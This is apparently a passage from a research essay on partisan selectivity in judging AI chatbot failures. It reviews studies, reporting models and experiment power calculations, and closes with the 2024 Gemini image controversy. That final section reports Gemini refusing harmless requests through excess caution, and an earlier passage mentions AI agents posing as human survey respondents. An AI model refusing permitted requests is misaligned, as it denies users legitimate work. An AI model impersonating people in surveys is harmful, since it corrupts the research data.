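Beliefs about the other party could also contribute. Buterbaugh, Ng and Gawronski (2026) studied 455 people in *Double Standards and Moral Misperceptions Among Political Partisans* and found that both Democrats and Republicans saw their opponents as more spiteful and as more supportive of undemocratic candidates and partisan violence. The perceived difference on violence was larger among people who thought the two parties differed more in how well they follow norms. They found no double standard on the other variables.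 The study did not involve AI, and its positive results concern beliefs about opponents, so they don't show that anyone excused the same act in an ally. But someone who thinks the other party is spiteful may be quicker to assume malice when a chatbot from a company friendly to that party insults his own side.

### Different values

Some people think an insult is worse when its target has less power. By that standard, a chatbot that mocks Black Americans behaves worse than one that mocks white evangelicals. Black voters mostly support Democrats and white evangelicals mostly support Republicans, so people who apply this standard can appear to be judging by party.

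This principle can also raise the selectivity score if only one party holds it. Suppose Democrats hold it and rate the two insults at 85 and 65, while Republicans think all such insults are equally bad and rate both at 70. The score is ½ × (20 + 0) = 10, although nobody took party into account. Averaging the parties' gaps cancels a difference in severity only if both parties see that difference.

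Republicans might also accept the principle but disagree about who has power. A conservative who thinks conservatives have little influence in universities or technology companies could see a chatbot's joke about conservatives as the powerful mocking the weak. Both parties would then apply the same rule and reach opposite verdicts.

Differences in power can't explain every double standard. Two sitting senators have about the same power, so power can't explain why someone would condemn a false charge against one more than the same charge against the other. This explanation also fits poorly with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that people worried more about harm to corporations or the news media depending on which they liked, even though both are powerful.

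### Answers that cheer for one's side

People face no penalty for inaccurate survey answers, so they can use them to support their party. A Republican who was barely bothered by a chatbot's joke about a Republican governor might still try to help his side by calling it "very wrong". Political scientists call this partisan cheering, and they test for it by paying people to be accurate. In experiments that John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics by more than half. When the researchers also paid people for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank further.

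Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove every distortion. Little and Nunnari paid participants for accurate guesses about how many other people would support a measure. In the experiment on arguing, people who learned their side early still made more skewed guesses than people who learned it late. Learning early affected these guesses about half as much as it affected people's own stated support, but the two questions differ, so payment may not explain the difference.

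Researchers can pay people for accuracy only on factual questions, such as how often the chatbot makes similar mistakes about members of each party. They can't do this for how strongly people condemn the false story about the senator, because there is no correct amount of condemnation. Insincere answers can still have consequences. People face no penalty for giving a chatbot's answer an insincere thumbs-down, just as they face none for answering a survey insincerely, and the company can't easily tell which complaints are sincere.

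### How to tell bias from the alternatives

A few additions to the senator experiment would help separate these explanations. To address beliefs about intent, researchers could tell participants that outside auditors traced the false charge to a mix-up between two people with the same name, and found as many such errors about Democrats as about Republicans. If people still condemned the answer more when it hurt their own side, they could not justify this by pointing to a pattern of hostility unless they distrusted the auditors, which a follow-up question could check. Researchers could also use Little and Nunnari's method, telling half the participants the senator's party before the details of the case and the other half afterward.

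Changing the chatbot's maker would provide another test. Readers in both parties see most chatbots as left-leaning, which could make Republicans quicker to suspect malice. Suppose Republicans put the chance of a deliberate smear at 0.82 for a Republican target and 0.33 for a Democratic one, while Democrats put it at 0.33 for both. On the same condemnation scale as before, the gap would be 24 points for Republicans and zero for Democrats. With a maker seen as right-leaning, the pattern should reverse. If simple loyalty is the cause, both parties should show a gap whichever company built the chatbot.

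To test whether values explain the difference, researchers would have to vary the victim's power separately from the victim's party. The chatbot could defame a wealthy Democratic donor, a wealthy Republican donor, a Democratic farmworker or a Republican farmworker. People who care about power should be angrier when the victim is a farmworker, while partisans should be angrier when the victim belongs to their own party.

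Cheering should decrease when it costs money. Participants could receive a $2 bonus and decide how much to spend on publicizing a correction. If they spent more when the target belonged to their own party, they would be doing more than cheering. But they might also spend more because they believed the company had acted on purpose, so the experiment would also need the auditors' findings.

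## The view that two partisan publics can hold AI companies to account between them

People who judge AI failures selectively may still hold companies to account. Democrats and Republicans each have a strong motive to look for failures that hurt their own side. Together they might catch more failures than a neutral public that cared moderately about all of them. Pessimists doubt that complaints from one side are enough to hold a company to account.

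### Complaints instead of inspections

The optimistic case draws on research into how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. Congress does little direct monitoring, and *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) disputes the view of some scholars that this is neglect. It contrasts routine inspection, which it likens to a police patrol, with a fire alarm system, in which citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain to Congress when something goes wrong. Fire alarms take Congress much less work, and an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave well.

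Outsiders can't inspect millions of private conversations with a chatbot, but users see the answers they get. A Republican activist who regularly asks a chatbot about Republican senators is doing unpaid checking that a regulator would otherwise have to do.

This view is weak because the people who raise the alarm have a stake in the matter. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, noted that their reports are not necessarily credible. Drawing on a model by Lupia and McCubbins, she argued that they can still be believed if they put some effort into complaining, would face a penalty for lying, or are known to want the same thing as Congress. A party activist who posts a screenshot may meet none of these conditions, since posting takes little effort, his followers may forgive an exaggeration, and he wants his party to win.

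Biased complaints can still inform the public if people can check them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) shows this with a model of an election in which a voter judges an incumbent whose rival reports only the incumbent's mistakes. The voter learns nothing from reports she can't check, because the rival would allege a mistake whether or not there was one. If she can check them with almost no effort, every mistake the rival reports is real. If the incumbent also publicizes her own successes, the two candidates together pass on all the evidence they have, and the voter learns as much as she would from an honest neutral observer. In a related model, Gentzkow and Kamenica find that adding persuaders, or making their interests more opposed, can't reduce how much their audience learns.

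The rival reports any mistake he can prove, while a selective Democrat reports only those that hurt Democrats. She more closely resembles an interest group in Cameron and Gordon's model that always wants the same policy and publicizes only the evidence that favors it. Such a group can push an incumbent into a policy that the incumbent believes is wrong. A company that heard only from Republicans might similarly make its chatbot gentler on Republicans than the facts justify. Complaints from Democrats could offset that pressure, although Cameron and Gordon did not model two opposing groups.

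Complaints can also distort a company's choices if some mistakes are easier to prove than others. Suppose a company must decide whether its chatbot should answer questions about politicians' legal troubles or refuse them. It believes answering is better, and it is right about such choices 75% of the time. If it answers, it has a 25% chance of being wrong, and critics can prove the mistake in 80% of those cases, so the risk of a scandal is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If it refuses, it has a 75% chance of being wrong, but critics can prove that the refusal did harm in only 20% of those cases, so the risk is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. A company that only wants to avoid scandal will therefore refuse, even though it believes answering is better.

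In Cameron and Gordon's model, an incumbent with imperfect judgment makes this kind of choice whenever

π₁ / π₀ > q / (1 − q)

where *q* is the chance that her judgment is right, π₁ is the chance that evidence turns up about the option she thinks best, and π₀ is the same chance for the alternative. Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. The distortion disappears if she can also prove her successes, but a company can't easily get credit for all the senators its chatbot didn't defame. Two vigilant parties might therefore end up with a chatbot that avoids politics.

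### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

Wikipedia provides evidence that opposing partisans can improve something together. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied more than 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred editors' politics from how much text each had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). They treated an article's team as more polarized when its editors' scores varied more. A computer program trained on Wikipedia editors' ratings sorted the articles into six grades of quality.

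Polarized teams produced better articles than one-sided teams or teams of moderates. This held after Shi and colleagues accounted for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. Raising polarization by one unit multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other subjects.

The figure of 19 makes the effect seem larger than it is, because it applies to a one-unit increase in variance. That is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between −1 and +1. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the same scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12%.

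The articles' discussion pages suggest how mixed teams did it. The most polarized third of teams covered a slightly narrower range of topics than the least polarized third but used a much wider vocabulary. Polarized teams argued more but were less abusive, and they cited Wikipedia's rules more often, such as the requirement for a neutral point of view. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, likewise describes political polarization among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

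Shi and colleagues could not assign editors to teams at random, so people who choose to work with opponents may simply be better editors. Their measure of editors' politics was also rough. Among 28 American editors who stated a party, it correlated with their answers at only 0.35.

A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that Wikipedia forces opponents to deal with each other. It has one article on each topic, so liberals and conservatives who care about the topic have to settle on one text, under shared rules and with administrators who can lock the page. Democrats and Republicans who complain about a chatbot don't have to agree on anything. Balance also mattered on Wikipedia, because disputes were more bitter and often ended with someone banned when a lone editor challenged a like-minded group.

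### How few voters punish their own side

The pessimistic case starts from how people act when punishing misconduct means giving up something they want. For *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked 1,691 Americans to choose 16 times between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other traits varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or prosecuting journalists who accused the governor of misconduct. The undemocratic candidate could come from either party, and when that party changed, the victim's party usually changed too.

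When the candidates came from different parties and neither had taken an undemocratic position, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When their party's candidate took an undemocratic position, the share fell by 8.3 points to 54.8%, which means that about 13% of the candidate's supporters within the party deserted. Graham and Svolik estimate that voters were about half as harsh on their own party's violations as on the other party's, and supporters of both parties showed this double standard.

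The vast majority of respondents had correctly rated such acts as undemocratic in a survey one to three weeks earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain their leniency. They were unwilling to give up a seat to enforce a standard they shared.

Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. The night before Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik could compare how the vote had changed since 2016 among them and among people who voted on election day. Voters crossed party lines to punish him only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by six points.

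A candidate can still lose because a small number of supporters defect. Across all the hypothetical contests, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3%. But in contests where the candidates had the combinations of party and policy usually seen in real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points.

The 13% figure probably understates how many people would act against an AI company, because a Democrat gives up very little by complaining that a chatbot defamed a Republican, whereas deserting her own candidate helps a Republican win. The comparison with voting fits better when the chatbot's maker has a political reputation, as Grok's does. A Republican who likes Elon Musk may not want to hurt his company over a false story about a Democrat. The Democrats angriest about the story may never have used Grok, so they have no subscription to cancel, just as Gianforte's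 opponents had no votes to take from him.

Accountability may depend less on whether the parties agree about a company than on whether their judgments respond to what it does. Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, separate two effects of motivated reasoning. People with different preferences come to hold different beliefs, and everyone's beliefs respond less to how well a politician performs. In their model, it is generally the weaker response that damages accountability. If Democrats rate a company at 30 out of 100 and Republicans rate it at 70, but both ratings fall by 10 after each failure, the company still has a reason to prevent failures. If neither rating moves, the company has much less reason to prevent them, even if the parties agree.

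### A model of who reports what

A small model with invented numbers makes it easier to compare the two cases. Suppose each party reports a failure that hurts its own side with probability 0.6 and one that hurts the other side with probability 0.1. If the parties report independently, the chance that at least one of them reports a partisan failure is

1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64

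If each party has a 0.2 probability of reporting a failure with no partisan target, such as a wrong drug dose, the probability that at least one party reports it is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The last column of the table shows what happens if only the governing party's complaints lead to sanctions.

| Who the failure hurts | Governing party reports it | Opposition reports it | Someone reports it | Sanction, if only the governing party counts |
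|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing party | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Opposition | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| Neither party | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

Selectivity makes partisan failures more likely to be detected. If both parties spread the same effort evenly, each would report any partisan failure with probability 0.35, and the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.65² = 0.58. This is lower than the 0.64 under selective reporting because evenhanded parties more often both report the same failure. The difference supports the optimists, although it is small.

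The advantage of selectivity disappears if a penalty requires both parties to complain, as it might when a law needs votes from each. The probability that both report a partisan failure is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 if they are selective and 0.35² ≈ 0.12 if they are evenhanded. Selectivity therefore helps accountability when one determined complainant is enough, as in a lawsuit, but hurts it when opponents have to act together.

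The optimistic case also needs both sides to have similar leverage. If only the governing party's complaints count, a failure that hurts that party is six times as likely to bring a sanction as one that hurts the opposition. A company with limited time for repairs would then work mainly on the failures the governing party complains about. Partial leverage narrows the gap. If an opposition complaint is half as likely to be effective as one from the governing party, the chance of a sanction is 0.62 for a failure that hurts the governing party and 0.37 for one that hurts the opposition. Courts, customers and the prospect of a change of government can all give the opposition some leverage.

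The model also leaves out false complaints. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about Republican politicians, of which 20 are real failures. Republicans report 12 of the failures, but they also complain about 49 (5%) of the 980 harmless answers. Only 12 of their 61 complaints, about one in five, are then justified. A company that can't easily tell which ones may start to ignore them all. Cameron and Gordon describe the same danger in the courts, where the Supreme Court may stop listening to a judge who dissents too often.

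Agreement on the facts is therefore essential, but it is also what selective judgment damages most. Cameron and Gordon's hopeful result depends on hard evidence and on voters who weigh it rationally. They warn that without trusted fact-checkers, politicians can dismiss true accusations as fake, and that "all bets are off" if voters favor evidence that fits what they already believe. A judge or company engineer who can check the chatbot's records to see what it said may be a better audience for a complaint than the public.

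Even with equal leverage and agreed facts, two partisan publics would miss many failures that hurt neither party. If the three kinds of failure in the table were equally common and each party spread its effort evenly over them, each party would report each kind with probability 0.3, and at least one party would report 51% of the nonpartisan failures instead of 36%. Partisan conflict could lower that share by drawing attention away from nonpartisan failures. A patient who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot may never find out, and no activist is looking on the patient's behalf. For failures like that, somebody has to test the models routinely, without waiting for a complaint, which is the kind of oversight McCubbins and Schwartz called a police patrol.

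## What experiments with AI have tested so far

The model of who reports what uses invented rates, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed only which party an AI failure hurts. Experiments that changed something else are only indirect evidence about partisan selectivity, but they give some idea of how small an effect such an experiment should be designed to detect.

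### Slanted answers

People seem to trust an AI model more when they think it shares their politics. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments on politically biased text and images from generative AI, with 513 participants in all. Those who thought the bias matched their views accepted the AI more readily and relied on it more. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their smartphones, and to let AI approve loans or moderate social media. Messer attributes this to users treating the AI as a social actor and taking its agreement with them as a sign of objectivity.

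If so, people will find it easier to excuse an AI failure by calling the output true. But Messer measured acceptance and reliance, not blame. The result also depends on how well participants thought the AI matched their views, and people who already like AI may be quicker to feel that it agrees with them. The samples were also small. An experiment that splits 171 people (a third of Messer's total) into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.43 standard deviations.

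A politically biased model can also sway people who don't share its politics. In the experiments in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants who talked with a biased model shifted their opinions and budget allocations toward its side, whichever party they supported. A Democrat might therefore trust a right-leaning chatbot less than a Republican does and still move toward its position.

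Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports on a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 topics. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies. Democrats saw a left lean in the models of seven, but thought it was milder than Republicans did.

The parties largely agreed about the direction of the slant and disagreed about its size. If people saw only what suited their party, Democrats would have called most of these answers neutral. The agreement is mildly encouraging for accountability, since people have to agree on what a model did before they can agree on what should follow.

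In an answer about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition because an execution allows no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments for both sides. In general, when the researchers told models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, thought the answers were better and were more willing to consider using the model. The Polarization Research Lab notes that perceived left-leaning slant fell especially sharply among Republicans.

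In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of ratings covering major models released by late summer 2025. Democrats and Republicans both rated the quality of left-leaning and right-leaning answers, which allows a two-by-two comparison. Each party rated answers that leaned its own way higher than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers with no lean.

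The preference for one's own side was therefore weaker than the preference for balance, which everyone shared. This result calls for caution because one-sided answers also leave things out, so readers may have marked them down for being incomplete. The answers also had no victim. A reader who calmly prefers balance on tariffs can still be furious when a chatbot falsely accuses a senator she supports of a crime.

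An AI can fail by being neutral. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person should decide. Google quickly fixed the problem. Hardly anyone in either party would defend that answer, yet it favors neither side. Ratings of perceived slant therefore can't replace ratings of how wrong an answer is.

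The researchers' accounts differ on which model leans furthest left because they describe different rounds. In the May 2025 release, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, followed by those of Musk's company xAI, according to Harrison. Those figures average all of a company's models. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) reports on single models from the same release. Readers saw a left lean in the answers of OpenAI's o3 on 27 of the 30 topics and no lean in those of Gemini 2.5 on 21. In the late-summer round, xAI's Grok ranked as the most left-leaning.

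The Washington Post tested six models in 2026 by checking whether each answer presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93% of cases.

| | May 2025 | Late summer 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
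| Method | Readers' ratings, averaged by company | Readers' ratings of major models | The Post's check for arguments from each side |
| Strongest left lean | OpenAI | Grok | GPT-5.5 |
| Weakest lean | Google | Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Instructions to the model can greatly change such results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes a rerun of the Post's test. Removing the 30-word limit on answers reduced the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments to 62%, perhaps because 30 words left too little room for a second side. Removing the rest of the Post's general instructions as well reduced the share to 34%.

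Google's models had the weakest political lean each time, but the company whose models had the strongest lean changed. Researchers who study AI failures therefore shouldn't assume that participants' beliefs about a company's lean match the latest ranking, and should ask about those beliefs in the same survey.

### The name on the chatbot

A model's answers can differ greatly from what its maker's reputation suggests. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, is a well-known critic of "woke" AI, but readers who didn't know which model they were rating thought Grok leaned left. Yet when Renault and colleagues analyzed 1,671,841 fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, they found that the people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. The reverse was true for Perplexity.

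In Renault and colleagues' survey experiment, the party split over Grok appeared when the researchers disclosed the source of the fact-checks, which suggests that the name caused the split rather than the wording. But people may respond to the name for different reasons. A Republican might trust Grok because he uses it every day or because of Musk's politics.

The requests on X also include many likely AI failures. When Grok and Perplexity checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other false, so at least one was wrong. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts on X matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

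Reactions on X to the wrong verdicts are hard to use as evidence of selectivity, because the verdicts against each party differ in number and come from different kinds of posts. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. A Republican who complains more often about wrong verdicts against his side may therefore be seeing more verdicts against it. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing a few wrong verdicts, writing one version of each about a Democrat and one about a Republican, and showing the versions to people at random.

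DiGiuseppe and Robison had people discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT after showing some of them a warning about the chatbot. One group saw no warning. Another read that AI models can be biased, but not in which direction. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party, and one of these also read unwelcome facts about OpenAI's Sam Altman. In that group, Democrats read that he had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to help reelect President Biden.

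| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data lean toward the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 |

The warning about training data accounts for 0.27 of the 0.34 points lost under the strongest message, or about four fifths. The extra effect of mentioning Altman's politics is small enough to be chance. This experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence about how people respond to a claim of slant than about how they respond to a maker's political allies. The general warning, which didn't specify the direction of the bias, had almost no effect. People seem to have cared about bias mainly when told it ran against their own party.

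The change was large enough to affect how many people gave up their misconception completely. Among those who got no message, 34.4% did, compared with 22.1% of those who got the strongest message.

Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. After either partisan warning, suspicion was about equally common in both parties, and the drop in ChatGPT's persuasiveness didn't differ significantly between them. Strong partisans didn't react significantly more than weak ones either. This is a little surprising, since Taber and Lodge's most opinionated students were the most biased, but detecting differences between subgroups takes far more participants than detecting an average effect.

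DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined the transcripts and found that people who had seen the strongest warning wrote and argued more, much as Taber and Lodge's students produced objections to arguments they disliked. The researchers had expected that people who distrusted ChatGPT might put in less effort or dismiss its arguments.

These responses may have been reasonable, since someone who hears a credible claim of bias should take it into account. The experiment was not designed to distinguish that from party loyalty.

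### Parties that use AI to deceive

Jungherr and colleagues came closer to measuring condemnation. In their third study, one group read that Democratic candidates were using AI to make fictional videos of their opponents saying or doing questionable things, a second group read the same about Republican candidates, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that "Using AI is not how political campaigns should act." The table shows the average rating in the group that read nothing, and how much higher it was in the other two groups.

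| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 5.19 | 5.27 | 5.11 |
| Democrats deceive | +0.56 | +0.50 | +0.54 |
| Republicans deceive | +0.84 | +0.62 | +0.23 |

Partisans objected more after reading about deception by either party, including their own, but they objected more strongly when the other party was guilty. The difference was 0.28 points for Democrats and 0.31 for Republicans. If the culprit's party takes the place of the target's in the formula for the selectivity score, the score is

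½ × (0.28 + 0.31) ≈ 0.30 points

The gap is about 0.17 standard deviations, roughly a third of the 0.51 average in Ditto and colleagues' 51 experiments. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.45 points, assuming equal groups and using the standard deviations that Jungherr and colleagues give, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Answers about worry showed a slightly larger gap of 0.20 standard deviations in each party.

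Comparing partisans with independents helps show where the gap comes from. Democrats reacted about as strongly as independents to their own party's deception and somewhat more strongly to the Republicans'. Republicans reacted about as strongly as independents to the Democrats' deception but much less strongly to their own party's. Only this Republican leniency, a difference of 0.39 points, is clearly larger than the margin of error of about 0.3. Because it is also the largest of four comparisons, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

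The survey statement was also about AI in campaigns in general, not about the guilty party. A Republican who read about Republican fakes and gave the statement a low rating may have meant that AI has legitimate uses, while still thinking the fakes were wrong. A direct question about the videos could produce a larger or smaller gap.

Each party's videos attacked its opponents, so the victim changed along with the culprit. Jungherr and colleagues' first study suggests a way to separate their effects. They asked 1,199 Americans about campaigns' uses of AI without naming a party. About 68% said that deepfakes attacking an opponent violated campaign norms, and about 69% said the same of deepfakes that flattered the campaign's own candidate. A flattering fake deceives voters but has no obvious victim. Researchers could therefore tell people that a party had made flattering fakes and measure the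 partisan gap again. If the gap stayed the same, sympathy for the victim could not be its main cause. If it shrank, the size of the decrease would be a first estimate of how much the victim matters.

The changes in the guilty parties' favorability were small. After reading about their own party's deception, Democrats rated their party 0.12 points lower on a 7-point scale, and Republicans rated theirs 0.14 points higher. Opponents had little room to rate the guilty party lower. Democrats who had read nothing already gave the Republican Party an average of 1.99, where 1 is the lowest rating.

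Jungherr and colleagues' results also leave open the possibility of a small penalty. They set 0.216 standard deviations as the smallest change large enough to matter, and they could rule out changes of that size for nearly all the ratings. But a penalty as large as the partisan gap in objections to AI, which is 0.17 standard deviations, would fall below that limit and could have gone undetected.

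The exception was that Republicans who read about Republican deception rated the Democratic Party 0.19 points lower. Perhaps the story made them defensive. But the study made 12 comparisons of this kind. If the stories had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result.

Reading about the deception instead increased support for stopping AI development. In a 2026 article in *Political Communication*, Jungherr and colleagues report that 29% of the control group in their second study supported stopping it, compared with 38% of those who read that candidates from all parties used AI to deceive. In the third study, support among Democrats rose from 28% by 12 points when the culprits were Republicans and by 7 points when they were Democrats. Support among Republicans started at 39%, rose by 5 points when the culprits were Democrats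 and did not change when they were Republicans. In both parties, support therefore rose 5 points more when the culprits came from the other party, as selectivity predicts, but either difference alone could be due to chance.

Republicans who read about their own party's deception also moved 0.27 points, on a 7-point scale, toward putting innovation ahead of safety in AI regulation. Democrats who read the same story moved 0.28 points toward safety. This matters more to AI companies than how people rated the parties, because it suggests that a scandal can raise demand for regulation among the people whose side was hurt and lower it among the rest.

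These findings come from short written descriptions that people read once, in June 2024. Jungherr and colleagues warn that real cases bring vivid images, press coverage and conversations with friends, which could have stronger effects. They also didn't try to make the third study's partisan samples representative. Still, people did take in which party was guilty, since more than 90% of every partisan group later named it correctly.

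### False headlines that suit one side

The closest study to an experiment that switches the target is from research on social media. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) asked Democrats and Republicans what should happen to false headlines, only some of which suited their own party. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want a false headline removed (a probability of 0.69 versus 0.34) and to say they would report one as harmful (0.49 versus 0.27). Republicans were more likely to see removal as censorship (0.65 versus 0.29).

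Appel and her coauthors separate two possible causes of such differences. "Party promotion" is how much more a person supports removing headlines that suit the other side than headlines that suit her own. The "preference gap" is the difference between the parties that remains after accounting for party promotion. The selectivity score measures something close to party promotion and leaves out the preference gap, which is a difference in general harshness.

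Invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose Democrats support removing 72% of headlines that suit Republicans and 66% of those that suit Democrats, while Republicans support removing 31% and 37%, respectively. Each party is 6 points more likely to support removing headlines that suit the other side, so the selectivity score is 6 points. A study that used only headlines that suit Republicans would find the parties 41 points apart. Of those, 35 points would come from a disagreement about whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all, but readers might attribute the whole gap to partisan bias.

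The same disagreement could affect judgments of AI. If Republicans dislike removal in general, they may oppose withdrawing a chatbot that has defamed a Republican, even if they are furious about what it said. A survey that asks only about withdrawal would make them look indifferent, so surveys should also ask about penalties that don't involve removal, such as damages or a public correction.

The headlines also differ from AI failures. A false headline that suits Democrats may praise a Democrat without harming any Republican. People can also suspect its writer of lying, while a chatbot's false charge may be an accident. Still, the study shows that researchers can vary which side a falsehood helps and ask members of both parties the same question about it, which is most of what a test of AI failures needs.

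### An experiment that changes only the target

The missing experiment would put the false bribery charge into the two-by-two design, with one cell for each combination of the participant's party and the senator's. The senator would be fictional, because people already have opinions of real ones. The description would not name the chatbot's maker, at least in the basic version, so that Grok's or ChatGPT's reputation could not affect the result.

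The number of participants depends on the smallest selectivity score worth detecting. If ratings have a standard deviation of σ and each cell has *n* people, the average in each cell has a standard error of σ/√*n*. The selectivity score adds and subtracts four such averages and halves the result, so its standard error is also

½ × √(4σ²/*n*) = σ/√*n*

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true score must be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80%). If δ is the true score in standard deviations, each cell therefore needs

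*n* = (2.80/δ)² = 7.84/δ²

| What the experiment should detect | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A selectivity score of 0.2 standard deviations | 196 | 784 |
| A selectivity score of 0.1 | 784 | 3,136 |
| A gap of 0.2 within each party | 392 | 1,568 |
| A difference of 0.2 between the two parties' gaps | 784 | 3,136 |

The last two rows need more people because they don't average over both parties. So an experiment with 784 people could show that Americans are selective at a level of 0.2 but be far too small to show which party is more selective.

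The choice of row depends heavily on which existing estimate is used. If AI failures produced the average bias in Ditto and colleagues' review, about 30 people per cell would be enough. Detecting the gap of 0.17 standard deviations that Jungherr and colleagues found would take about 270 per cell. But that gap combines anger at the culprit with sympathy for the victim, and a chatbot with no known maker has no party affiliation to provoke anger. If sympathy accounts for half of the gap, the effect would be about 0.085 standard deviations, and the experiment would need roughly 1,085 people per cell, or 4,340 in all. That is feasible, since Jungherr and colleagues' third study was close to that size. An experiment with 196 people per cell would probably miss an effect that small.

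Researchers could use fewer participants by asking each person about several failures, such as the false charge, an insult and a refusal to list a senator's achievements. If the three ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, their average has 60% of the variance of a single rating. Each cell would then need about 470 people instead of 784 to detect a score of 0.1, measured in standard deviations of a single rating. But someone who reads three stories about wronged Republicans may guess the purpose of the study. Adding a story about a wrong drug dose between them would make the pattern less obvious and let researchers measure how much people condemn a failure with no partisan target.

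Some participants will not notice the senator's party. If one in ten misses it and reacts as if she had none, a true score of 0.2 will appear as 0.18, and each cell will need 242 people instead of 196. Online surveys now also have to screen out AI agents that pose as people. DiGiuseppe and Robison ended their survey with an optional programming task that humans rarely attempt, and excluded anyone who finished it in under seven seconds.

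Fifth and sixth cells for independents would provide a baseline for comparing both parties. Trial runs should confirm that average condemnation is well below 100. The questions should cover blame and penalties as well as how wrong the answer was.

A null result would also be useful if the sample were large enough. With 784 people per cell, the 95% interval around the score would extend about 0.07 standard deviations each way, or less than 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. A score near zero would then mean that people hardly consider party when judging a chatbot that invents a bribery charge. Insults and unequal treatment would need separate scores.

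## How the parties reacted to real AI failures

Until someone runs that experiment, real incidents are the main evidence of how people react when an AI failure hurts one political side. Five controversies between February 2024 and early 2026 can be compared by what the model did, whom it hurt, who objected or made excuses, and how fast the maker responded. Someone nearly always spoke up for the injured side. The other side's opinion is harder to establish, because a Democrat who said nothing about a false charge against a Republican may have excused it or may never have heard of it.

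### Gemini's historical images

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black founding fathers, a female pope and Nazis of several races. The generator also seemed to refuse all requests for pictures of white men, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. Both count as AI failures because the pictures got history wrong and the refusals treated people differently by race.

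On Wednesday, February 21, Google admitted that its AI image generator was "missing the mark", and on Thursday it stopped the tool from making pictures of people (Axios, *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies*). On Friday a senior vice president apologized in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) and blamed two mistakes. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

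Most of the criticism of Gemini came from the right. Elon Musk called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational", and the New York Post put the story on its cover. House Republicans shared the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America", although Google had built Gemini.

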